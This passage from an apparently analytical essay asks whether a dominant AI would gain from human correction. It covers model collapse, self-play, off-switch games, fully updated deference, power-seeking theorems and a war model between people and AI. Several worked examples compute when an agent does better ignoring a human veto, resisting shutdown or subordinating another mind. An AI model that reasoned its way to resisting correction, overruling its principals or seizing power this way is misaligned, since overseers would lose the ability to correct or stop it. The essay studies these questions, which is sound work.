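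Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models stopped deteriorating when each generation's output was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. In the simplest case they worked out mathematically, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if they accumulate.

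So an AI doesn't need living people to retain what people once knew. The experiments measure only how well a model still matches its original data, so they don't test whether it needs living people for anything else. An archive, like a brain scan, also goes out of date. The AI could use sensors and its own experiments to keep learning about rivers and concrete, but it couldn't learn from them what objections people would have raised to a new dam.

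### When the world supplies the correction

An AI can do without critics where it has another reliable way to detect its errors. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and then beat the strongest conventional chess program. The rules determined whether each game was a win, a loss or a draw, regardless of how AlphaZero had evaluated its position, so AlphaZero could use the results to correct its evaluations.

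The same method works for questions with checkable answers. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that improved its reasoning through rewards for correct final answers, with no human examples of how to reason. Its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. However, it had first learned from a great deal of human writing.

Mathematics has an even better source of correction, because software can check each step of a formal proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this feedback to train itself by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later systems have gone much further. But people had to translate the Olympiad problems into formal language for AlphaProof, and a proof checker can't verify that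 a translation preserves the original meaning.

Self-play also has a weakness, which researchers discovered in KataGo, a program that learned Go mostly by playing itself and became far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won by luring KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same strategy worked on other leading Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it. KataGo remained vulnerable to such attacks even after training to resist them.

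KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this fault, because both sides had the same blind spot. This suggests that an AI looking for its own mistakes needs an opponent with different interests. The opponent that exposed the fault was trained only to beat KataGo, and the rules of Go, not KataGo, determined whether it had won. That opponent was also a machine, so the case isn't evidence that a superintelligence would need people.

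A dominant AI could copy this arrangement wherever a test outside its control can show who is right. It could reward a critic for predicting that a batch of concrete will crack, then load the concrete to see whether it does. No such test exists for whether the valley is worth flooding, so a critic on that question would depend on the AI's approval and have a reason to flatter it.

Some tests also come too late to help. A ruler can find out whether his guards will shoot on command by giving the command, but if they refuse, he may not get another chance.

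### Assigned critics and real ones

Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this assigned disagreement with real disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups with a member who sincerely disagreed came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate.

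If the result applied to machines, a superintelligence couldn't get the full benefit of dissent by ordering its advisers to dissent. But part of the effect is probably social. People may take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker was told to make it, and the speaker may give up sooner. An AI could in principle judge an argument without caring whether anyone believed it.

The experiments on language models offer some support for a narrower version of the result. Telling a model to think differently is much like appointing a devil's advocate, and it had little effect on programming mistakes or on the number of ideas in a metaphor. KataGo's opponent presumably had no sincere opinions about Go either, but it differed in that its training rewarded it only for winning. A machine critic's sincerity may therefore matter less than whether it gains by being right when the listener is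 wrong.

### Where people still add accuracy

People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams fell short of the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts the shortfall at 0.35 and finds that people improve by 0.53 standard deviations with an AI's help. Results varied widely between tasks.

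In most of these experiments, people had the final say and could misuse the AI's advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Few of the experiments included this feedback.

A dominant AI would make the decisions itself. The closest test of that arrangement is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 40,762 diagnoses that physicians made of 2,133 written cases and had five language models diagnose the same cases. A formula then combined the answers, giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate, so no doctor could overrule a model.

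The five models together outperformed 85 percent of the physicians, but adding physicians made the diagnoses more accurate. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and a single physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases. On these figures, a physician could supply the correct diagnosis that a given model missed in roughly 10 to 20 percent of all cases.

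The best of those models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and people have less to add to newer systems. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 cases. All five systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases, and every physician who answered missed it too in seven of those, so there was one case out of 150 in which at least one physician made a diagnosis that all the systems had missed. This is a stricter test than asking what a single model missed, and eight cases are too few to show a trend. But the result is what one would expect if the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that people also make.

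People have a better record in forecasting, at least against older models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events that had already been decided. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other research and any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens. Still, the average squared error of human forecasts on the website Metaculus was 0.084, about half that of the best model, even though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

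Spiro also found that the models' biases on different topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. The finding rests on only five topics, but it would make sense if models learned some of their errors from human writing. In that case, people would be poor at catching those errors.

In all these experiments, the physicians and forecasters were free to say what they thought. People living under a dominant AI might not be, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what the AI could learn from them.

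### Needing people's labour

An AI that no longer needed human judgement might still need human labour. Today's AI systems depend on people to mine metals, run chip factories and repair power lines, and an AI that killed those people would soon stop working. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guesses that keeping current AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will need human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself and grow without any human labour within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance it will never happen.

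They differ mainly over robots. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that production could grow quickly once they are useful. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output annually, they would be making about 10 million a year within a decade. Lee doubts the robots would last. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't much use. He notes that Starship's delivery robots, which six years ago seemed to him about to appear everywhere, still haven't done so.

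Lee also thinks an AI might lack knowledge that nobody has written down. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The factory workers resemble skilled slaves whose masters rewarded them for knowledge the masters lacked. An AI that depended on such workers would have reason to treat them well, but also to learn their jobs.

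An AI that depends on human labour has a strong reason to keep people alive but a much weaker reason to leave them free. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Tens of millions of workers could probably stop such an AI by refusing to cooperate. Cotra wants researchers to track how many workers AI needs, because once the number falls to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might get by with people who had been coerced or had joined it willingly.

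## When a powerful agent gains from being corrected

A ruler marching on a neighbouring city will usually welcome factual correction, such as news that the bridge ahead has collapsed. He will be less glad of goal correction, such as an order to go home from someone with the power to stop him.

Critics often offer facts and opinions together. Peng Dehuai attacked both the false harvest figures and the policy that rested on them. Mao could have used Peng's facts and ignored his opinion of the policy, but he lost both by purging him.

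The distinction is also less clear when an agent's goal is to do what someone else wants. If a doctor cares only about following her patient's wishes, "I don't want the operation" is a fact she needs to know. Computer scientists at Berkeley built on this idea to describe an AI that would have its own reasons to let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan, and it can do one of three things:

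1. It can carry out the plan without consulting her.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts alone, it expects

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits, and she knows exactly what the plan is worth to her, she allows a good plan and stops a bad one. The robot then expects

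0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Her veto is worth 4 to the robot, even if the robot has no special respect for her authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who always judges correctly is never worse than acting alone, and is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

Real people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting yields

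0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This beats 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting alone yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if she errs less than 5 percent of the time. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is:

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting alone | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays if she errs less than |
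|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for someone who might err. Waiting gives such a robot a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and stopping, which can't exceed the better of the two.

Sometimes the robot is right not to wait for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

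The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. If she approves every good plan, deferring to her never leaves the robot worse off than acting alone, even if she misses most of the bad plans. But when the robot is 60 percent confident that its plan is good, deferring does leave it worse off if she vetoes more than two thirds of good plans, even if she stops every bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

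Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its gain from waiting is

*σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*

Here *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *s* measures how quickly her willingness to approve a plan rises with the plan's value. If the switch operated at random, *s* would be zero and the robot would lose |*μ*|*c*. The robot gains from her veto only because her decision depends on something it doesn't know.

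If designers respond by making an AI less confident than its evidence warrants, they also make it less useful, because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent has goals of its own

Unlike most rulers, the robot in the game wants only what the human wants. Suppose instead that +10 and −10 measure what a plan is worth to the agent, while the human judges perfectly what is good for her. If their interests agree on four plans out of five, her veto affects the agent as if she erred 20 percent of the time. Waiting for her decision then yields 4, still more than the 2 the agent gets by acting alone. If their interests agree on only half of all plans, waiting yields 1, and the agent does better acting alone.

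Better human judgement won't help in this case, because it only makes the human more reliable at stopping plans that suit the agent but not her. An agent that is 95 percent sure a plan serves its own goals would accept her veto only if their interests agreed more than 95 percent of the time.

*The shutdown problem* (2024) suggests that it is hard to design agents that avoid this conflict. It proves theorems and concludes from them that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether people press a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

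### Free information

An agent that rejects correction of its goals can still ask for advice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideally rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931.

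Suppose the agent will learn one of several possible pieces of evidence, *E*, each with probability *p*(*E*). Good's theorem is that

Σ *p*(*E*) × (best expected result after learning *E*) ≥ best expected result without learning

The theorem holds because the agent can still do what it would have done anyway, whatever it learns. It therefore loses nothing by learning, and it gains if the evidence might improve its decision. Mill thought that rulers who ban contradiction give up something valuable, and the theorem shows when an ideal reasoner would agree.

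The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value.
- The information is free, which means that it costs nothing and doesn't change the agent's options or what it wants.
- The agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and then choose the best option.
- The possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, and exactly one of them will turn up.

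*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to agents who are unsure what they have observed but update in a suitable way.

For a dictator, the condition most likely to fail is that getting information has no downside. Gorbachev's freer press informed the public as well as him, which changed what he could do next. He might have been better off learning the same facts privately.

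In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that AI systems will meet the other conditions. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, as some people do, may avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading. Exact conditionalization also takes too much computation in complicated cases, so a real system could only approximate it. An AI that knows it is only approximating may have reason to refuse free information.

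For example, suppose an agent is 95 percent sure of a plan and its adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the adviser objects, there is still a 68 percent chance that the plan is good, so the agent should go ahead. The advice therefore can't change its decision, and its expected payoff is 9 whether it listens or not. But if it thinks there is an even chance that any objection would make it panic and drop the plan, its expected payoff from listening falls to 8.75, so it would do better not to ask.

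### Why advice isn't a veto

Even an agent that meets all of Good's conditions may refuse to give anyone a veto. Neth describes an AI assistant called Rob deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Letting her decide is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But people mishear, lie and deceive themselves. If the chance that her answer is misleading is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking.

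The limit is so low because a good booking is worth 45 on average, while a bad one loses only 5. Rob still values Alice's opinion, or at least has no reason to avoid hearing it, but he wants to be free to ignore it.

The same thing happens with the 60 percent plan. If the human errs 30 percent of the time, her veto and her advice are both worth 3 to the agent, because it would follow her advice anyway. If she errs 45 percent of the time, obeying her yields 1.5, while hearing her advice and going ahead regardless yields 2. The agent never gains more from a binding veto than from the same opinion given as advice.

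This comparison assumes that she says the same thing either way, but people who fear the listener often don't. Suppose she misjudges 10 percent of plans when she is safe, but approves every good plan and nine in ten bad ones when the agent can punish her for objecting. Accepting her honest veto yields 5 and listening to her frightened advice yields 2.4, so the agent gains by giving up some of its power.

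A powerful agent could get honest advice without giving its adviser a veto. It would be enough to make her safe, perhaps by letting someone else decide whether she keeps her job. The agent could still ignore what she said. The argument from lost information therefore gives a ruler a much stronger reason to protect critics than to obey them.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants. The obedient robot can never do better than its owner's orders. They prove that the best possible robot always does at least as well as the obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if its owner never makes a mistake. In their simulations, a robot that learned from orders became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for its owner.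 Its advantage over the obedient robot was eventually largest with owners who made many mistakes, although it took longer to learn what those owners wanted.

So even a benevolent agent has reason to overrule people who are bad at getting what they want.

These proofs assume that the robot correctly understands what its owner could want. Suppose it thinks she cares only about getting home quickly and cheaply, and she asks for a slow, expensive road along the coast. No weighting of speed and price would make sense of this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out something the owner cared about were less obedient than they should have been, while robots whose models included irrelevant extras were more obedient. They suggest that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

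### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only way to find out what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might prefer to learn from those and then decide for itself.

Suppose an agent with the 60 percent plan can either consult a human, who errs 10 percent of the time, or run its own study of what people want, which errs 5 percent of the time. Deferring to the human yields 5, while relying on the study yields 5.5. If their errors are unrelated, consulting her as well adds nothing, because the agent should believe the study whenever the two disagree.

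An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them, but the reason disappears once it has learned all it can. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that foresees this change may already object to a shutdown that would keep it from using what it expects to learn. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem as an objection by MIRI to the research programme of Stuart Russell, one of the game's creators.

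The same essay describes a hypothetical AI whose makers believe they have taught it to pursue human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. It would gladly accept correction about the colour. It would treat an objection to paperclips as irrelevant, because its makers never gave it any doubt about whether to make them.

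If the AI began with a range of possibilities that included what people really want, learning should bring it closer to their wishes, and they would need their veto less. The objection is strongest when what people really want lies outside that range. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that designers should make the range wide, but nobody knows how to be sure it is wide enough. People would also be relying on the AI to judge when it had learned enough to stop deferring to them.

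A further difficulty for the claim that domination defeats itself is that it depends on the agent knowing how little it knows. As the agent learns more, or merely becomes more confident, it values correction less. Unlike Deutsch's powerful man, who can get by without learning, an overconfident agent doesn't think there is anything to learn.

### Removing a ruler

Karl Popper thought people should not depend on their rulers' willingness to learn. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that because rulers are often bad or incompetent, political philosophers should ask how institutions can limit the damage rulers do, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. He distinguished governments that people can remove without bloodshed, for example at an election, from those they can remove only by a successful revolution.

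An election is a form of goal correction that works on rulers who refuse to be persuaded. Voters can replace a president with someone who wants something else, without first convincing him that he is wrong about the harvest or the war. They may choose badly, but they can correct that mistake at the next election.

Popper's argument concerns what is good for the people who live under a government. It also gives a ruler some reason to accept elections, since losing office in an election is much safer than losing it in a revolution. Pinochet lived for another 18 years after voters rejected him, while Ceauşescu died within days of losing control. But a ruler who doesn't expect a revolution has little use for a safe way out, so if he has enough power to refuse elections, he needs some other reason to accept them.

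### Lenders and the English Crown

One thing a powerful agent might gain from being corrected is money. The best-known case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and limited what the Crown could do. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that these limits made the Crown richer, because people would lend more to a government that could not easily cheat them.

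The earlier Stuart kings had often cheated lenders and merchants. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid that year's interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They went several years without interest and got their money back only in 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

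A lender who fears such treatment will charge for it. Suppose he can earn a safe 4 percent in Holland, and thinks the king has a 10 percent chance of repaying nothing. To do as well by lending to the king, he needs an interest rate *i* at which

0.9 × (1 + *i*) = 1.04

which is about 15.6 percent. If the chance of default falls to 2 percent, he needs only 6.1 percent. A king with the power to default therefore pays for it whenever he borrows, even if he never uses it.

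A king could promise to repay a loan, and would have some reason to keep his word if he wanted to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that this reason was often too weak. A king who might lose his throne in a war cares much less about his credit in ten years' time, so he is most tempted to break his promises when he most needs money.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against it. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. From 1694 the Crown did much of its borrowing through the new Bank of England, which could not lend to it without Parliament's approval. Parliament represented people with wealth, so the Crown could no longer take that wealth without their consent.

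Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast think England could not have defeated France without the borrowed money.

Other economic historians dispute how much of this was due to the new limits. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790* (2006), Sussman and Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. The rates moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that some of the later fall had nothing to do with Parliament. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries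 that gave property less protection. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward such reforms in the short run.

Cox (2012) defends the original account in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, arguing that the revolution was a watershed but crediting a different set of constitutional reforms.

A government that suddenly borrows sixteen times as much during a major war would normally pay higher interest, so high rates after 1688 don't show that lenders distrusted the new government as much as the old one. The rise in borrowing is therefore better evidence for North and Weingast's argument than the fall in rates. It isn't conclusive, because Parliament also voted much higher taxes, and lenders may have cared mostly about the revenue. But Parliament was probably more willing to vote taxes because it could control how the Crown spent them, so the limits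 on the Crown may still partly explain the increase in borrowing.

If North and Weingast are even roughly right, a ruler can gain a great deal from goal correction. The bullion the Crown seized in 1640 was worth less than a hundredth of what it borrowed in the nine years after 1688. The Crown benefited because other people had money it wanted and would lend it only if they could stop the Crown from taking more. The gain didn't come from better information.

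But the kings who had the power to default did not give it up to get cheaper loans. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne. In North and Weingast's words, the reforms "were forced, often violently, upon the Crown". William accepted the limits as part of a bargain that made him king and helped him fight France. This was much easier for him because he had never held the powers that James lost.

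The Crown also nearly won. North and Weingast think that England might have ended up like France and Spain if its kings had had a standing army to put down the first uprising. Lenders had influence because the king urgently needed money for a war with France, he couldn't seize enough of it, and Parliament had shown it could remove a king. A singleton with its own machines would face no war or parliament, and might be able to take everything it needed.

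Some rulers have needed their lenders only for a while. North and Weingast cite research showing that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts, but sometimes stopped when they found a more plentiful source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

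## What the lost options are worth, and to whom

Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290, after taxing away much of their wealth, and Parliament granted him a large tax partly in return. In 1294 he went to war with France and fell out with the Italian bankers who had lent to him for two decades. He could no longer borrow from Jewish lenders, though his taxes had left them too poor to have helped much. England did not openly readmit Jews until the 1650s.

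Edward may have lost almost nothing by his own standards. The people he expelled lost their homes, and England lost whatever they and their descendants would have done there over more than three and a half centuries.

### The irreversibility effect

Economists first worked out the value of keeping such options open by thinking about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that an irreversible act should require stronger justification when the decision-maker expects to learn more. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

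Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with an owner who can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. She doesn't yet know what the land will later be worth preserved or developed, but she will find out before the second period begins. She can use that knowledge to choose the better option only if she preserves the land now.

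Let *P* be the later value of preserved land and *D* the later value of developed land. An owner who waits and learns can expect the average of the better of the two, while one who forgets that she will learn counts only the better of the two averages. As in Good's theorem on free information, the first figure is never smaller:

E[max(*P*, *D*)] ≥ max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

The difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

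Here is an invented example with a mind in place of the land. An agent can subordinate another mind now, which is worth 6 to it. If it waits, it will learn whether the other mind would make a good partner. There is a 0.3 chance that it would, and the partnership would be worth 30. Otherwise the agent can still subordinate it, for 5. Waiting is worth

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5

Now suppose that the agent would lose 10 by leaving a bad partner free. An agent that expected to learn nothing would value the other mind's lasting freedom at 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = 2, and would subordinate it at once. An agent that expected to learn would wait, because immediate subordination would have to be worth more than 12.5 to be justified.

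Economists measure this advantage in two ways. The information is worth 7.5 to an agent that waits, because without it the agent would later subordinate the other mind for a payoff of 5. But waiting is only 6.5 better than acting now, and the agent's decision here depends on this smaller number. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, while Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of preservation.

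*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for decision-makers who strongly dislike benefits that vary over time. A ruler who can't get through this year without more money may be one of them.

### When waiting is irreversible too

A free mind might take control from the agent that left it free, which undeveloped land cannot do to its owner. The agent in the example therefore risks an irreversible loss whichever way it chooses. It loses an independent partner if it subordinates the other mind, and it may lose control of its own future if it waits.

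Suppose there is a probability *t* that the free party takes over while the agent waits, which leaves the agent with −40. Waiting is then better only if

12.5 × (1 − *t*) − 40*t* > 6

which requires *t* to be below about 12 percent. The limit depends a lot on how likely a good partnership is:

| Chance of a good partnership | Value of waiting if there is no takeover risk | Takeover risk above which waiting is worse |
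|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 3% |
| 30% | 12.5 | 12% |
| 50% | 17.5 | 20% |

These limits apply to the total risk over the whole wait, so if the agent needed ten years to find out whether the partnership would work, it could accept a takeover risk of only about 1.3 percent a year in the middle case. An agent that already has more can accept less risk from leaving a partner free. If it would lose 1,000 in a takeover instead of 40, it could accept a total risk of only about 0.6 percent.

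The agent can sometimes reduce the danger without dominating anyone. With a takeover risk of 20 percent, waiting is worth only 2. If the agent could cut that risk to 5 percent by spending 2 on defences, waiting would be worth about 7.9, which is better than subordination. Countries do this when they arm themselves against a neighbour instead of conquering it.

Domination might also be less final than the example assumes. Unlike extermination, it can be ended, since a master can free his slaves. If an agent could subordinate another mind now and still have the full partnership later, it would give up very little by dominating first.

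This plan has two problems. The agent has to find out whether the other mind would make a good partner, but people hide that kind of information from anyone who has power over them. The agent also has to survive giving up control. Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of slaves over his lifetime, wrote in 1820 that slavery was like holding a wolf by the ear, because slaveholders could neither keep hold of it nor safely let it go. He exaggerated the danger, since emancipation in the United States did not lead to the massacre that many slaveholders feared. But his fear was enough to make freeing people seem like an option he no longer had.

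### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Option value is first of all a reason for an agent to keep its own options open, though it can look like a reason to leave other minds free. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that agents with very different goals would tend to keep their options open. Their idealised agents always find the best plan for their goals. In their model, the world is a set of states with possible moves between them, and a goal assigns a reward to each state.

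For example, an agent might have a choice between shutting down, which is permanent, and staying on, after which it can settle in any of nine other states. There is one possible goal for each way of assigning ten different rewards to these ten states. An agent that cares about the long run aims to end up in the state with the highest reward. That is the shutdown state for one goal in ten, so 90 percent of the goals favour staying on.

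Turner and colleagues prove this kind of result for any starting goal, provided that the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. They define power as the best an agent can do, on average, across a range of goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of *n* states has power of

*n* / (*n* + 1)

By this measure, an agent with one option scores 0.5, an agent with two scores 0.67 and an agent with nine scores 0.9. A tenth option adds less than 0.01, so an agent that already has many options would gain little from the few that free people might add. It would lose much more if those people shut it down, because an agent with nine options would lose eight of them at once.

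So the same reasoning that leads an agent not to destroy options can lead it to dominate anyone who could close its own. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem shows much less than people have thought. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland had 90 states and staying on offered nine, about 91 percent of the shuffled goals would favour retiring to Dreamland permanently. So either designers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or we can learn little about what a real AI would do by counting states. Thorstad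 finds the second much more plausible.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good goals, but warn that this may be hard. Even an agent that valued its options might not value them enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want money but don't rob banks. Thorstad is less convincing when he cites GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. A model's response to an imaginary plan is weak evidence of what a more powerful model would do.

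Disempowering people could also close some of the dominant agent's own options, because it may leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad attributes this point to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which can conflict with a bias towards having more choices later. Seizing power opens up many new plans but makes the future less predictable, and Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

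*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are better predictors for agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, because a little extra power may not be worth a fight, while total power would help with almost any goal. This counts against the view that domination defeats itself, since the agents with the best chance of dominating everyone would also have the most reason to try.

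### Whose options count

An agent can gain options while everyone else loses them. A king who abolishes elections can choose policies that voters would have rejected, but his subjects lose the choices that depended on their consent. The effect on the world's options is harder to work out, because they include possibilities that neither the king nor his subjects have thought of.

In the early fifteenth century, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean, some of them as far as East Africa. After the last voyage ended in 1433, the Ming court stopped sending them, and nobody else in China could carry on without its support. Because Europe had rival courts, Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down, whereas a single ruler could have closed off that option.

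The Ming dynasty lasted another two centuries, so its decision didn't bring it down. Europe kept the option open, but the people of the Americas would have been far better off if every court had refused Columbus. Keeping more options open allows more bad futures as well as more good ones.

A dominant agent can easily make a choice that benefits it slightly and harms others a great deal. In the invented example, if we lower the chance of a good partnership to 3 percent and ignore the risk of a takeover, waiting is worth 5.75 to the agent, so it gains 0.25 by subordinating the other mind at once. If a good partnership would have been worth 500 to everyone else, they lose 15 on average, in addition to what the subordinate suffers.

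The others could offer the agent 1 to wait, and both sides would benefit. But they would need some assurance that it wouldn't take the payment and subordinate the other mind anyway.

### Bargains that nobody can enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied this difficulty in wars between states. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is normally some peaceful division that both would prefer. Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one, and found two main reasons: each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, or one side can't credibly promise to keep the bargain.

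In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to conflict between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals. The most serious commitment problem arises because AI systems keep getting stronger. A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this can lead to war.

People and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide in each of two rounds. If they fight in the first round, the winner gets everything in both rounds, but the war destroys a fifth of the resources, leaving 160 units. People have an 80 percent chance of winning now, so fighting gives them 128 units on average and gives the AI 32. If they keep the peace, there are 200 units to share. Both would prefer a division that gave people 150 and the AI 50 to fighting.

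By the second round, however, people would have only a 20 percent chance of winning. Fighting then would get them 16 units on average, so the AI would have no reason to leave them more than that. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first round, they would end up with 116, less than the 128 they could expect from fighting immediately. So they attack, even though nobody has misjudged anything and both sides would have done better under an enforceable treaty.

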